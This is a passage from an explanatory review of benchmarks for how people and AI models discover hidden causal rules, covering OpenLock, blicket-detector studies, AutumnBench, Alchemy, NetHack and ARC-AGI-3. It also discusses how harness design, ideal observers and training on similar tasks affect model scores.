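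The colour rule alone could account for the students' faster start. Seven levers make 42 ordered pairs, three of which open the door. A player who tries pairs at random without repeating any needs 10.75 attempts on average to find the first solution. If the player uses only the four grey levers, there are 12 pairs and the average falls to 3.25. This reduction is larger than the one Xiang and colleagues observed in people, and it requires no knowledge of causal graphs.

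The graph shape, by contrast, is most useful after the first solution. Even if a model has identified that the room has a common cause, it still has to find out which lever comes first, and it can't get that from the old room's solutions. Once it has found one solution, it can use the shape to find the next by keeping the first lever and changing the second, or by doing the opposite in a common-effect room. Gemini needed barely more than one attempt for its second solution, so it evidently used the shape as soon as it could. The evidence for GPT-5.2 and Claude is much weaker, since neither improved significantly even at the second solution.

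Gemini also had less room to improve. Even without help, it took 4.75 attempts to find its first solution, slightly fewer than people took after practising. A room with three solutions takes at least three attempts to finish. Counting only the attempts beyond that minimum, people cut theirs by 39% and Gemini by 29%, which looks more like a difference of degree.

Another of Xiang and colleagues' arguments conflicts with the original human data. They report that one graph shape was easier for the models than the other, while people showed no such difference, and take this as a sign that models rely on habits from training rather than abstract causal knowledge. The students showed no significant difference in their first four-lever room, but by the fifth room they needed significantly more attempts in common-effect rooms. They also did in the final rooms after three-lever practice. Common-effect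 rooms were also harder for GPT-5.2 and Gemini.

Edmonds and colleagues suggest a reason for this that would apply to any player. In a common-cause room, a player who chooses the wrong first lever finds out immediately because it doesn't move. In a common-effect room, three of the four grey levers can be moved from the start, so the player often discovers a mistake only at the second lever.

Xiang and colleagues didn't test models with solutions from the other graph shape, the comparison that revealed the students' knowledge of shape. A fairer test would let models play the same six rooms as people and then enter a room of either shape. Analysing the students' results separately for each solution would also show whether knowing the shape helped them find the first solution. We can't tell whether people and models differ in kind until someone does both.

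Even a perfect result on OpenLock would not show how much a player had learned, because the environment has only two graph shapes. A player could store both as templates and decide which one fits. This is a form of transfer, but it is easier than learning Alchemy's constraints, which allow thousands of different chemistries.

### Children and the blicket detector

Psychologists use the term "overhypothesis" for a belief about which kinds of causal rules are possible. Learning one is much like learning a generator's constraints. Psychologists often study this learning with a blicket detector, a toy machine that lights up when the right blocks, called blickets, are on it. Some machines need one blicket and others need two. A child who assumes that one is always enough might try each block alone on a two-blicket machine, see no light and wrongly conclude that none of them is a blicket.

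*Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested 85 children aged four and five with a virtual detector. Each child first watched a demonstration of two machines. The demonstration made clear to about half the children that one machine needed one blicket and the other needed two, but it was ambiguous for the rest. The children then played freely with a third machine and three new blocks, two of which were blickets.

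Children who had seen both kinds of rule were more likely to try enough combinations to identify the blickets (71%, compared with 32% of the others; p = 0.002). Knowing which rules were possible therefore led to more informative experiments, but these children were clearly better at naming the blickets only when the machine needed just one blicket.

The researchers compared the children with two ideal observers that knew the 11 possible combinations of rule and blickets. If the combinations are equally likely, telling them apart takes log₂ 11, or 3.46, bits of information, and each test provides at most one bit. The observer that planned ahead needed 3.55 tests on average, the fewest possible with yes-or-no results. The observer that picked the most informative test at each step needed 3.72.

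The children ran about 12 tests each and often repeated combinations. About two thirds of them tried the same blocks in a different order, and some checked whether the machine would light up when empty. These tests are sensible for children who don't know that order doesn't matter and that an empty machine stays dark. The programmers gave the ideal observer both rules, so it had no use for such tests. Its lead over the children therefore reflects those rules as well as its better planning. The same problem would complicate any comparison between people and Alchemy's ideal observer.

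A companion study, *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (Kosoy, Chan and colleagues, 2022), tested reinforcement learning agents on a symbolic version of the detector. After up to 120,000 episodes, agents with memory did well on rules they had trained on, but no agent did well on held-out ones. The researchers suspect memorisation but warn that there were very few rules to learn from. There are three ways to choose two blickets from three blocks, and two kinds of machine, which makes six rules. Some agents trained on four of these and were tested on the other two, much like an agent that has encountered only four of the six switch wirings.

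Adults don't always do as well as young children on this task either. Kosoy and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which children were better than adults at learning that a machine needed two blickets. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which language-model agents had the adult bias, reliably inferring one-blicket rules but failing on two-blicket ones. The models may have picked up this bias from text written by adults. On this task, models resemble adults more than adults resemble young children, which makes it harder to treat people as a single group when comparing them with models.

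### AutumnBench

The largest of these comparisons is *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). It introduced AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds with many kinds of hidden rule, including simulations of plant growth and strategy games. Players first explore a world for as long as they like, without rewards. They then face one of three tasks: filling in a hidden part of a scene, noticing when a rule changes, or reaching a target arrangement. The researchers wrote each world by hand instead of drawing its rules from a generator, so AutumnBench tests whether players can discover unfamiliar rules, but not whether they have learned a generator's constraints.

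People scored 90.2%, compared with 27.5% for o3, the best of the five models in the main experiment. In a later check, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.9%. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best current ones would do.

The human score of 90.2% also overstates how well the average participant did. The study recruited 517 people online, and 20 of them attempted each of the 129 tasks. Because many participants seemed to make little effort, Warrier and colleagues used the 80th percentile of the 20 scores on each task, whereas each model had only one try. If five people solve a task and 15 fail, the human score for that task is 100%.

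People and models explored in clearly different ways, and this comparison depends less directly on the choice of percentile. Resetting the world and waiting to see what would happen each made up about 12.5% of people's distinct actions. For every model, the two together made up less than 7%. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, and repeating a sequence with one change is a controlled experiment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between actions before and after a reset averaged 0.64 for people and 0.19–0.36 for the models. However, Warrier and colleagues note that they haven't shown that resetting causes better scores.

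Poor exploration can explain only part of the gap. People triggered 92.5% of the worlds' rules at least once while exploring, and Claude 4 Sonnet triggered 82.5%. Models that triggered more rules in a world tended to score higher there, but the correlations were modest (about 0.3 to 0.4). In the scene-filling task, models often kept using the rules they had inferred even after identifying evidence against them.

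Warrier and colleagues gave a conventional program direct access to each world's true simulator, but it still scored well below people on all three AutumnBench tasks. The program planned at most ten steps ahead, and some worlds behave randomly. A low score can therefore reflect weak planning or poor handling of randomness, even when a player knows every rule.

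## Why tasks are hard to make both interpretable and rich

Nobody knows what score a perfect learner would get on AutumnBench. Its designers wrote the 43 worlds one at a time, so an ideal observer has no prior probabilities to start from. Alchemy has an ideal observer, but its world contains little besides stones, potions and a cauldron. Most environments that test how agents discover rules similarly lack either a known ideal score or a rich world.

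### Accessible and interesting

Wang and colleagues designed Alchemy to be both interpretable and rich. They wanted the generator's true parameters to be accessible, so that a tester could compare any agent with a Bayesian learner that is given them. They also wanted the structure to be interesting, meaning that it shares properties with difficult real tasks: parts combine in new ways, some things cause others, abstract concepts are useful, and the player has to act in a sensible order.

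Most earlier environments for meta-learning, they argue, were either interpretable or rich, but not both. Researchers fully understand bandit (slot-machine) problems, but these contain little structure to learn. Popular robot-control benchmarks hide only one parameter, such as the goal's position, which an agent can find without clever experiments. Other researchers had treated collections of Atari games or CoinRun levels as task distributions but could not say what the tasks had in common, so they had only intuition to judge whether practice on some tasks should help with the rest.

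Accessibility is a matter of degree. Anyone can download Procgen's generator and read it. Calculating the probability of each set of rules the generator might have sampled, given what an agent has seen, is much harder. Choosing the best action given those probabilities is harder still, which is why even Alchemy's ideal observer plans only one trial ahead.

### Counting causal graphs

The two aims conflict partly because the number of possible rules grows so quickly. Take the causal graphs on n labelled variables in which no variable can influence itself, even indirectly. Every such graph has at least one variable with no incoming arrows, which gives a way to count them. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k variables that have no incoming arrows. Each of these may or may not send an arrow to each of the other n − k variables, which makes 2^(k(n − k)) possibilities, and the others form a smaller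 graph of the same kind. Graphs with several such variables come up more than once, and alternating signs correct for this:

a(n) = Σ (−1)^(k+1) C(n, k) 2^(k(n − k)) a(n − k), summing over k from 1 to n, with a(0) = 1.

For three variables, the sum is 36 − 12 + 1 = 25. The last column of the table shows how long a computer would take to check every graph once at a billion graphs per second.

| Variables | Possible graphs | Time for one pass |
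|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | Negligible |
| 5 | 29,281 | 0.03 milliseconds |
| 7 | 1.1 billion | About 1 second |
| 10 | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | About 132 years |

An ideal observer that works from a list of possible causal graphs has to go through the list again for each imagined outcome of each action it considers, so it can't do much planning even with seven variables. In most environments, the agent also has to learn how strong each effect is, as well as which variables affect which.

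Designers keep the numbers down by adding constraints. In the five-node quiz that Dasgupta and colleagues used, arrows ran only from lower-numbered to higher-numbered nodes, which left 59,049 graphs with positive and negative arrows. If arrows could run either way, the formula above with 3 in place of 2 gives 3,068,281 graphs, about 52 times as many. Alchemy's far stronger constraints reduce the 8⁴⁸ conceivable tables of potion effects to 109 × 48 = 5,232 for a given set of stone appearances. These constraints make the ideal observer practical, but each one also rules out some worlds that could have surprised the agent.

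Exact inference is sometimes possible even when there are many hypotheses. In a bandit task, each slot machine's chance of paying out can be any number between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many hypotheses. But the player only needs to remember the number of wins and losses on each machine. With two machines and 20 pulls, there are 10,626 possible combinations of these counts, and a program can find the best pull for each by working backwards from the last pull. This shortcut depends on the machines staying the same after each pull. In Alchemy, an action changes the stone and uses up the potion, and a single result can bear on many potions and stones at once. Properties like these make an environment interesting, but they tend to rule out the shortcuts that would make exact inference tractable.

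Sampling methods can estimate the probabilities when there are too many graphs to list. A reference agent that uses these estimates is still useful, but its score is no longer known to be the best possible. If a trained agent matched that score, the tester couldn't tell whether both were near the optimum or both were well below it.

### Bandits, Alchemy, Procgen and NetHack

NetHack, a dungeon game from the 1980s, is hard to interpret even though its source code is public. Each new game shuffles which potion colour has which effect, much as Alchemy redraws its hidden rules. With 25 colours, there are about 1.6 × 10²⁵ ways to assign them. The source code lists every effect, so in one sense the ground truth is available to anyone. But a game can last tens of thousands of turns, and no program can calculate how a perfect player would use the potions. A NetHack score depends mostly on fighting,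 finding food and avoiding traps, so an agent could do well while learning very little about potions.

| Environment | Hidden rules that change between episodes | Reference for the best score | Main demands on the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-machine bandit | Chances of paying out | Exact optimum for the whole episode | When to stop experimenting |
| Alchemy | Stone values, potion effects and missing edges | Upper bound, and an ideal observer that plans one trial ahead | Working out a chemistry and planning with it |
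| Procgen | None that matter much | Approximate maximum, but no ideal learner | Recognising and reacting to new layouts |
| NetHack | Effects of unidentified potions, scrolls and other items | None | Exploration, survival and long-term planning |

Wang and colleagues group Procgen and NetHack together as environments too complex to analyse, but the two are complex in different ways. Procgen's games hold their causal rules fixed, so a better analysis wouldn't uncover hidden rules for the agent to work out. NetHack has many such rules, but it also contains so much else that a tester would struggle to isolate them.

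Wang and colleagues admit that Alchemy is narrow compared with real tasks and doesn't require long exploration. They say its main contribution is the approach of modelling an agent's knowledge in detail, as psychologists do with animals. They don't claim that its particular stones and potions are important.

### What a random seed cannot control

Kirk and colleagues, who surveyed 55 environments, argue that researchers shouldn't rely on procedural generation alone. In a purely procedural environment, a researcher can set only the random seed. They can decide how many levels to use for training, but can't choose levels with moving saws and no gaps, or train an agent on short levels and test it on long ones. Training and test levels come from the same distribution, and a low test score doesn't show which feature of the new levels caused it. If an environment has adjustable factors, researchers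 can run more precise tests, such as testing the agent on values between those it trained on, on values outside that range, or on familiar values in unfamiliar combinations.

This is an objection to generators that take only a seed, and designers can answer it by building adjustable factors into the generator. Kirk and colleagues recommend this combination themselves. With Alchemy's generator, a tester could train agents on rotated cubes and on graphs with three preconditions, but never on both at once. That would hold out 3 × 48 × 48 × 8 = 55,296 chemistries, a third of the total. If an agent did well on each complication separately but badly on these chemistries, the tester would know that the agent couldn't combine two things it had learned. The standard test episodes can't show this, since none of them has a rotated cube.

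Adjustable factors let a tester ask better questions, but they do not make exact inference easier. A researcher can double the gravity in a simulator and still not know what an ideal learner would do next. The factors also cover only what the designer thought of, so an agent might depend on a regularity that nobody made adjustable, as happened with the position of the coin in CoinRun.

### Diagnosis without an ideal observer

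Several of the methods in earlier experiments can partly make up for the lack of exact inference.

A symbolic version, like Alchemy's, removes perception and movement from the test. But it is a new design with its own difficulties, as the dispute over Alchemy's action format showed. It also gives the agent part of the answer, because its designers have already decided which objects and properties matter. In a world as varied as NetHack, working out which ones matter could be a large part of the problem.

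An oracle and a random player are often practical when an ideal observer isn't. The oracle needs only the current rules and a good planner, and the random player needs neither. In Alchemy, a tester with only these two would have reached much the same conclusions, because the oracle beats the ideal observer by just 4 points. The gap is small because ten trials share a chemistry, so an agent loses little by experimenting. If a wrong potion destroyed the stone, or if the chemistry changed after every trial, even a perfect learner would score well below the oracle. A tester without an ideal observer then couldn't tell how much of an agent's shortfall was avoidable.

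Giving the agent the rules, as WITNESS does, shows how much of a poor score comes from not knowing them. This requires rules that fit in a prompt and an agent that can use them. NetHack's rules would fill a book, and many of them are probably already in a language model's training data, so comparing scores with and without the rules would reveal little.

Deliberately breaking a regularity is the method that extends most easily to rich environments, because the tester only has to know one regularity and how to change it. Langosco and colleagues learned something important by moving the coin, without needing a theory of optimal play. In Alchemy, a tester could break the colour pairs by letting red and green act along different axes. An agent that relied on the pairs would waste potions, whereas one that had learned each colour separately would lose few points. However, a drop in score would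 be evidence both that the agent had learned the original constraint and that it was slow to abandon it. Testers would therefore draw opposite conclusions about which agent was better, depending on whether they wanted to reward learning or flexibility.

### New games instead of new draws

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a benchmark released in March 2026. An in-house studio made its 135 games by hand, without a generator. Players can try 25 of them online, and the foundation keeps the other 110 private for testing. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action. Nobody explains what the actions do or how to win. The games draw on basic knowledge about objects, shapes, simple physics and other agents, and avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols.

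ARC-AGI-3's designers considered two games probably too similar if a single program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solvers joined together. Any two Alchemy chemistries would fail this novelty test, since the ideal observer is one program that handles all 167,424. Alchemy's designers wanted experience of one chemistry to help with the next, whereas ARC-AGI-3's designers wanted experience of one game to help as little as possible with another. The 50% threshold is fairly lenient. Two solvers of equal length that shared three quarters of their code would combine into a program only 37.5% shorter, so the games would count as distinct.

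As in WITNESS, there can be no ideal observer, so human performance is the reference. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of the ten finished every level. The human baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Scores use the squared ratio of human to agent actions, which WITNESS also adopted.

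A score of 100% is therefore much better than a typical person's. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs of human play that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. People lose credit for levels they don't finish and for taking more actions than the baseline.

The measure penalises slow starters in another way. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, because finishing so slowly would earn at most 4% of the credit for that level. But the levels come in a fixed order, so an agent that is stopped on the first one never reaches the others. An agent that would have played perfectly after long experimentation therefore looks the same as one that would never have understood the game.

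Some of the ground truth is still available, because the designers have the code. They used it to map the states a player can reach in each level and to calculate how often random play would win. On the opening level of the game ls20, which is a tutorial, the probability is exactly 1 in 355. In general, they wanted random play to solve a level at most once in 10,000 attempts. On levels small enough to map completely, the same method would also give the shortest solution, and therefore an oracle's score. It couldn't give an ideal observer's score, because that requires knowing how likely each possible rule was before play began.

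### The same model in two harnesses

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By late November, eight months later, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Models had become much better, but these figures also depend heavily on the harness.

OpenAI noticed the problem in July, when its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. ARC Prize's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only its moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI retained the reasoning and had the model summarise old material. With these two changes, the score rose to 38.3% and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

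The two changes address different losses, one of reasoning and the other of part of the record. A belief state depends only on what the agent has done and seen, so a model that loses its reasoning but keeps the full record can in principle work out its beliefs again before each move, though this is slow and leaves room for mistakes. If part of the record is lost, the model can't recover what was in it. At one character per cell, a frame takes 4,096 characters, so the record holds at most about 42 frames. One level of the public game vc33 takes people about 50 actions, so even an efficient player could lose the start of the level before finishing it. OpenAI published only the combined gain, which doesn't show how much each change contributed.

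ARC Prize responded, according to The Decoder, that its official scores use one standard set-up for every company so that comparisons are fair. *ARC-AGI-3* also gives evidence that harnesses can overfit. Researchers wrote harnesses for a few public games, and ARC Prize then tried them on the rest. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. This is a good reason to distrust harnesses that contain strategies for particular games, but a weaker reason to discard a model's reasoning, since remembering earlier reasoning is useful in any game and OpenAI uses the same settings in its ordinary products.

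By September, ARC Prize was publishing results for both arrangements. The table, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives scores on 55 private games. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The "provider adapter" preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long records.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
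|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning per move makes a large difference in the standard harness and almost none with the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter and the reasoning setting at "none". This is probably because a model in the standard harness has to reconstruct much of its understanding before every move, which extra reasoning helps it do, while a model with the adapter can build on its earlier work.

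The Next Web also criticises a widely repeated comparison between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the private games two months earlier. Astra's score comes from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

ARC Prize released its 2026 results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% in the standard harness, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 led in the standard harness with 81.2%. The set-up therefore affects the models' ranking as well as their scores. Gemini loses about 48 points in the standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra about 30, and Fable 5.2 about 17 if the 97.72% in ARC Prize's list came from the adapter. A standard harness treats all models alike in one sense,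 but it favours models that work well from their own short notes.

### Rules written as programs

A harness can also give the language model a method of reasoning. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that has the model write its current theory of a game as a program. Given a frame and an action, the program predicts the next frame. The harness runs the program on everything that has happened so far and reports each wrong prediction, so that the model can correct the theory. The model can then search for a plan inside the program without making any moves in the real game. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as the result differs from the program's prediction.

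On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Claude Code, a general programming harness in which it could already keep notes and run code. With Schema, the same model scored 99.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 62.3% to 96.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8 from 45.4% to 86.1%. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the best models can already understand unfamiliar environments and only need a harness that lets them use what they know.

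Schema does some of what Alchemy's ideal observer does, but it works with one program at a time instead of tracking every possibility. Many programs may fit the record equally well. The model can plan an experiment to distinguish between them, but it has to identify the ambiguity itself.

To see which parts mattered, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time and had Opus 4.8 play the ten longest games.

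| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No check against the full record | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| Theory written in prose | 58.8% |
| No stop after a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

Every part seems to help. With ten games, a single game can change the total by up to 10 points, so the ranking of the four reduced versions may be partly due to chance.

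In one case from this experiment, Opus 4.8 scored low because it planned poorly, though it had evidently learned most of what it needed to know about the game. On the fifth level of ls20, the player has to transform a symbol and carry it to a goal before running out of energy. Without the search, the model entered the level with a program that correctly predicted all 252 transitions it had seen. It then planned its route by hand and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the complete version. Because the score squares the ratio, the extra actions alone would cut its credit for the level to about 8% of what the complete version earned, before any cap.

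These results come from the public games, which ARC Prize refuses to use for official scores. The public games are easier, and a program that replays human solutions gets 100% on them. The model's familiarity with the games can't easily explain the gain from Schema, since both harnesses used the same model. But Schema's designers could look at the games while they worked. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported an earlier score of 98.98% in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, but they had rerun low-scoring games with a second model and kept the higher score for each. The later 99.2% uses a single model throughout.

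DiG-bench, the set of text games with hidden rules, gives better evidence that Schema isn't specific to ARC-AGI-3. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra won 11 of the 21 public games and lost 96 lives in the basic harness. With Schema, it won 19 and lost 34 lives. At maximum effort, it already won 19 in the basic harness, so Schema could add only two. Stronger models may need less of this kind of help. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra, without being asked, wrote the mechanics of ARC-AGI-3 games as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking them.

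### What an ARC-AGI-3 score measures

An ARC-AGI-3 score measures how efficiently a model and its harness together explore, remember, infer and plan in a new game. That may be exactly the right measure for deciding whether to use a system, but it doesn't isolate the model's ability to discover rules. Testers could separate these abilities with existing methods, by telling the model the rules or replacing its notes with a full record of the game, and measuring how much its score improves with each change.

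For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff went through 160 replays and reasoning records to try to identify why the models failed. This can reveal mistakes that a total score would not show, such as a wrong theory that the model never checks. In Alchemy, a tester can also calculate how many chemistries an agent's actions have ruled out, regardless of what the agent wrote about them. Testers can't do this for a game whose possible rules nobody has listed.

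A model may also score highly because the games resemble tasks it has trained on. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could train for an earlier ARC benchmark without ever seeing its private tasks. A model writes many similar tasks, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the reasoning that worked. With millions of such tasks, the private ones would be close to something in the training data. ARC Prize believes that this happened with its first two benchmarks, deliberately or not. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think used those benchmarks' colour code, referring to green as 3 and magenta as 6, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark's name.

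Such training is a form of meta-learning in which the slow loop runs over similar tasks. In Alchemy, an agent is supposed to learn what all the chemistries have in common, and a tester can check what it learned by changing one regularity. In ARC-AGI-3, learning what the games have in common would undermine the test, because the foundation wants to measure how people and models cope with something they haven't prepared for. Private games make this preparation harder, but they come from the same studio as the public ones and follow the same design principles, and outsiders can't inspect the training data. The rise to 100% could therefore reflect better general reasoning, better memory and some practice on similar games, and we can't tell from the score how much each contributed.

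### Environments written by language models

Hand-made games are also slow to produce. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 found that thinking of a new game was often harder than programming it. Language models can now do both. *AutoEnv* (2025) describes a system that treats an environment as a combination of how actions change the world, what the agent observes and what earns reward. Language models write the code. The project produced 36 environments with 358 levels, for about four dollars per environment on average. Most of the games in WITNESS also came from an automated pipeline.

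Environments written by a language model can vary in ways that those from a single generator can't. However often Alchemy redraws its chemistry, potions never interact with one another and stones never move by themselves. A language model can write one world in which they do and another with no potions. Keeping observations separate from rules, as *AutoEnv* does, also helps with diagnosis, because a tester can present the same rules in pictures or, with little extra work, in plain symbols.

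A tester can read each program, and so can state its rules, build an oracle, or change one rule and run the test again. The tester knows much less about what the environments have in common. The probability of each set of rules depends on the language model, its prompts and whatever filter removes bad results, and nobody can write that probability down. If the filter is strict, as it was for WITNESS, the surviving environments may reflect the filter as much as the model that wrote them. Such a collection has no ideal observer, and a tester who holds out some of the environments can't say in what way they are new.

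The number of environments can also overstate their variety. Ten games with different names and pictures may all be about collecting keys to open doors. Lampinen and colleagues' agents overfitted when trained on 195 graph structures, even with unlimited episodes, so 36 environments are unlikely to be enough for learning general constraints from scratch. The environments may also share unintended patterns. If the language model that generates them tends to put the goal in a corner or make red things dangerous, an agent can learn these tendencies, and a related model might share them without any training. Testing agents on environments made by a different model, or by people, would show how much of their success depended on such patterns.

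A language model could instead write generators, each with explicit probabilities and few enough hypotheses for exact inference. A person could check the code, and a program could calculate the ideal observer's score for every generator. Training an agent on some generators and testing it on others would show how it handles the hardest kind of change, in which the constraints themselves are new. The tester would know exactly what the agent could have learned within each generator, but would have no probabilities for the constraints that the language model might write next.
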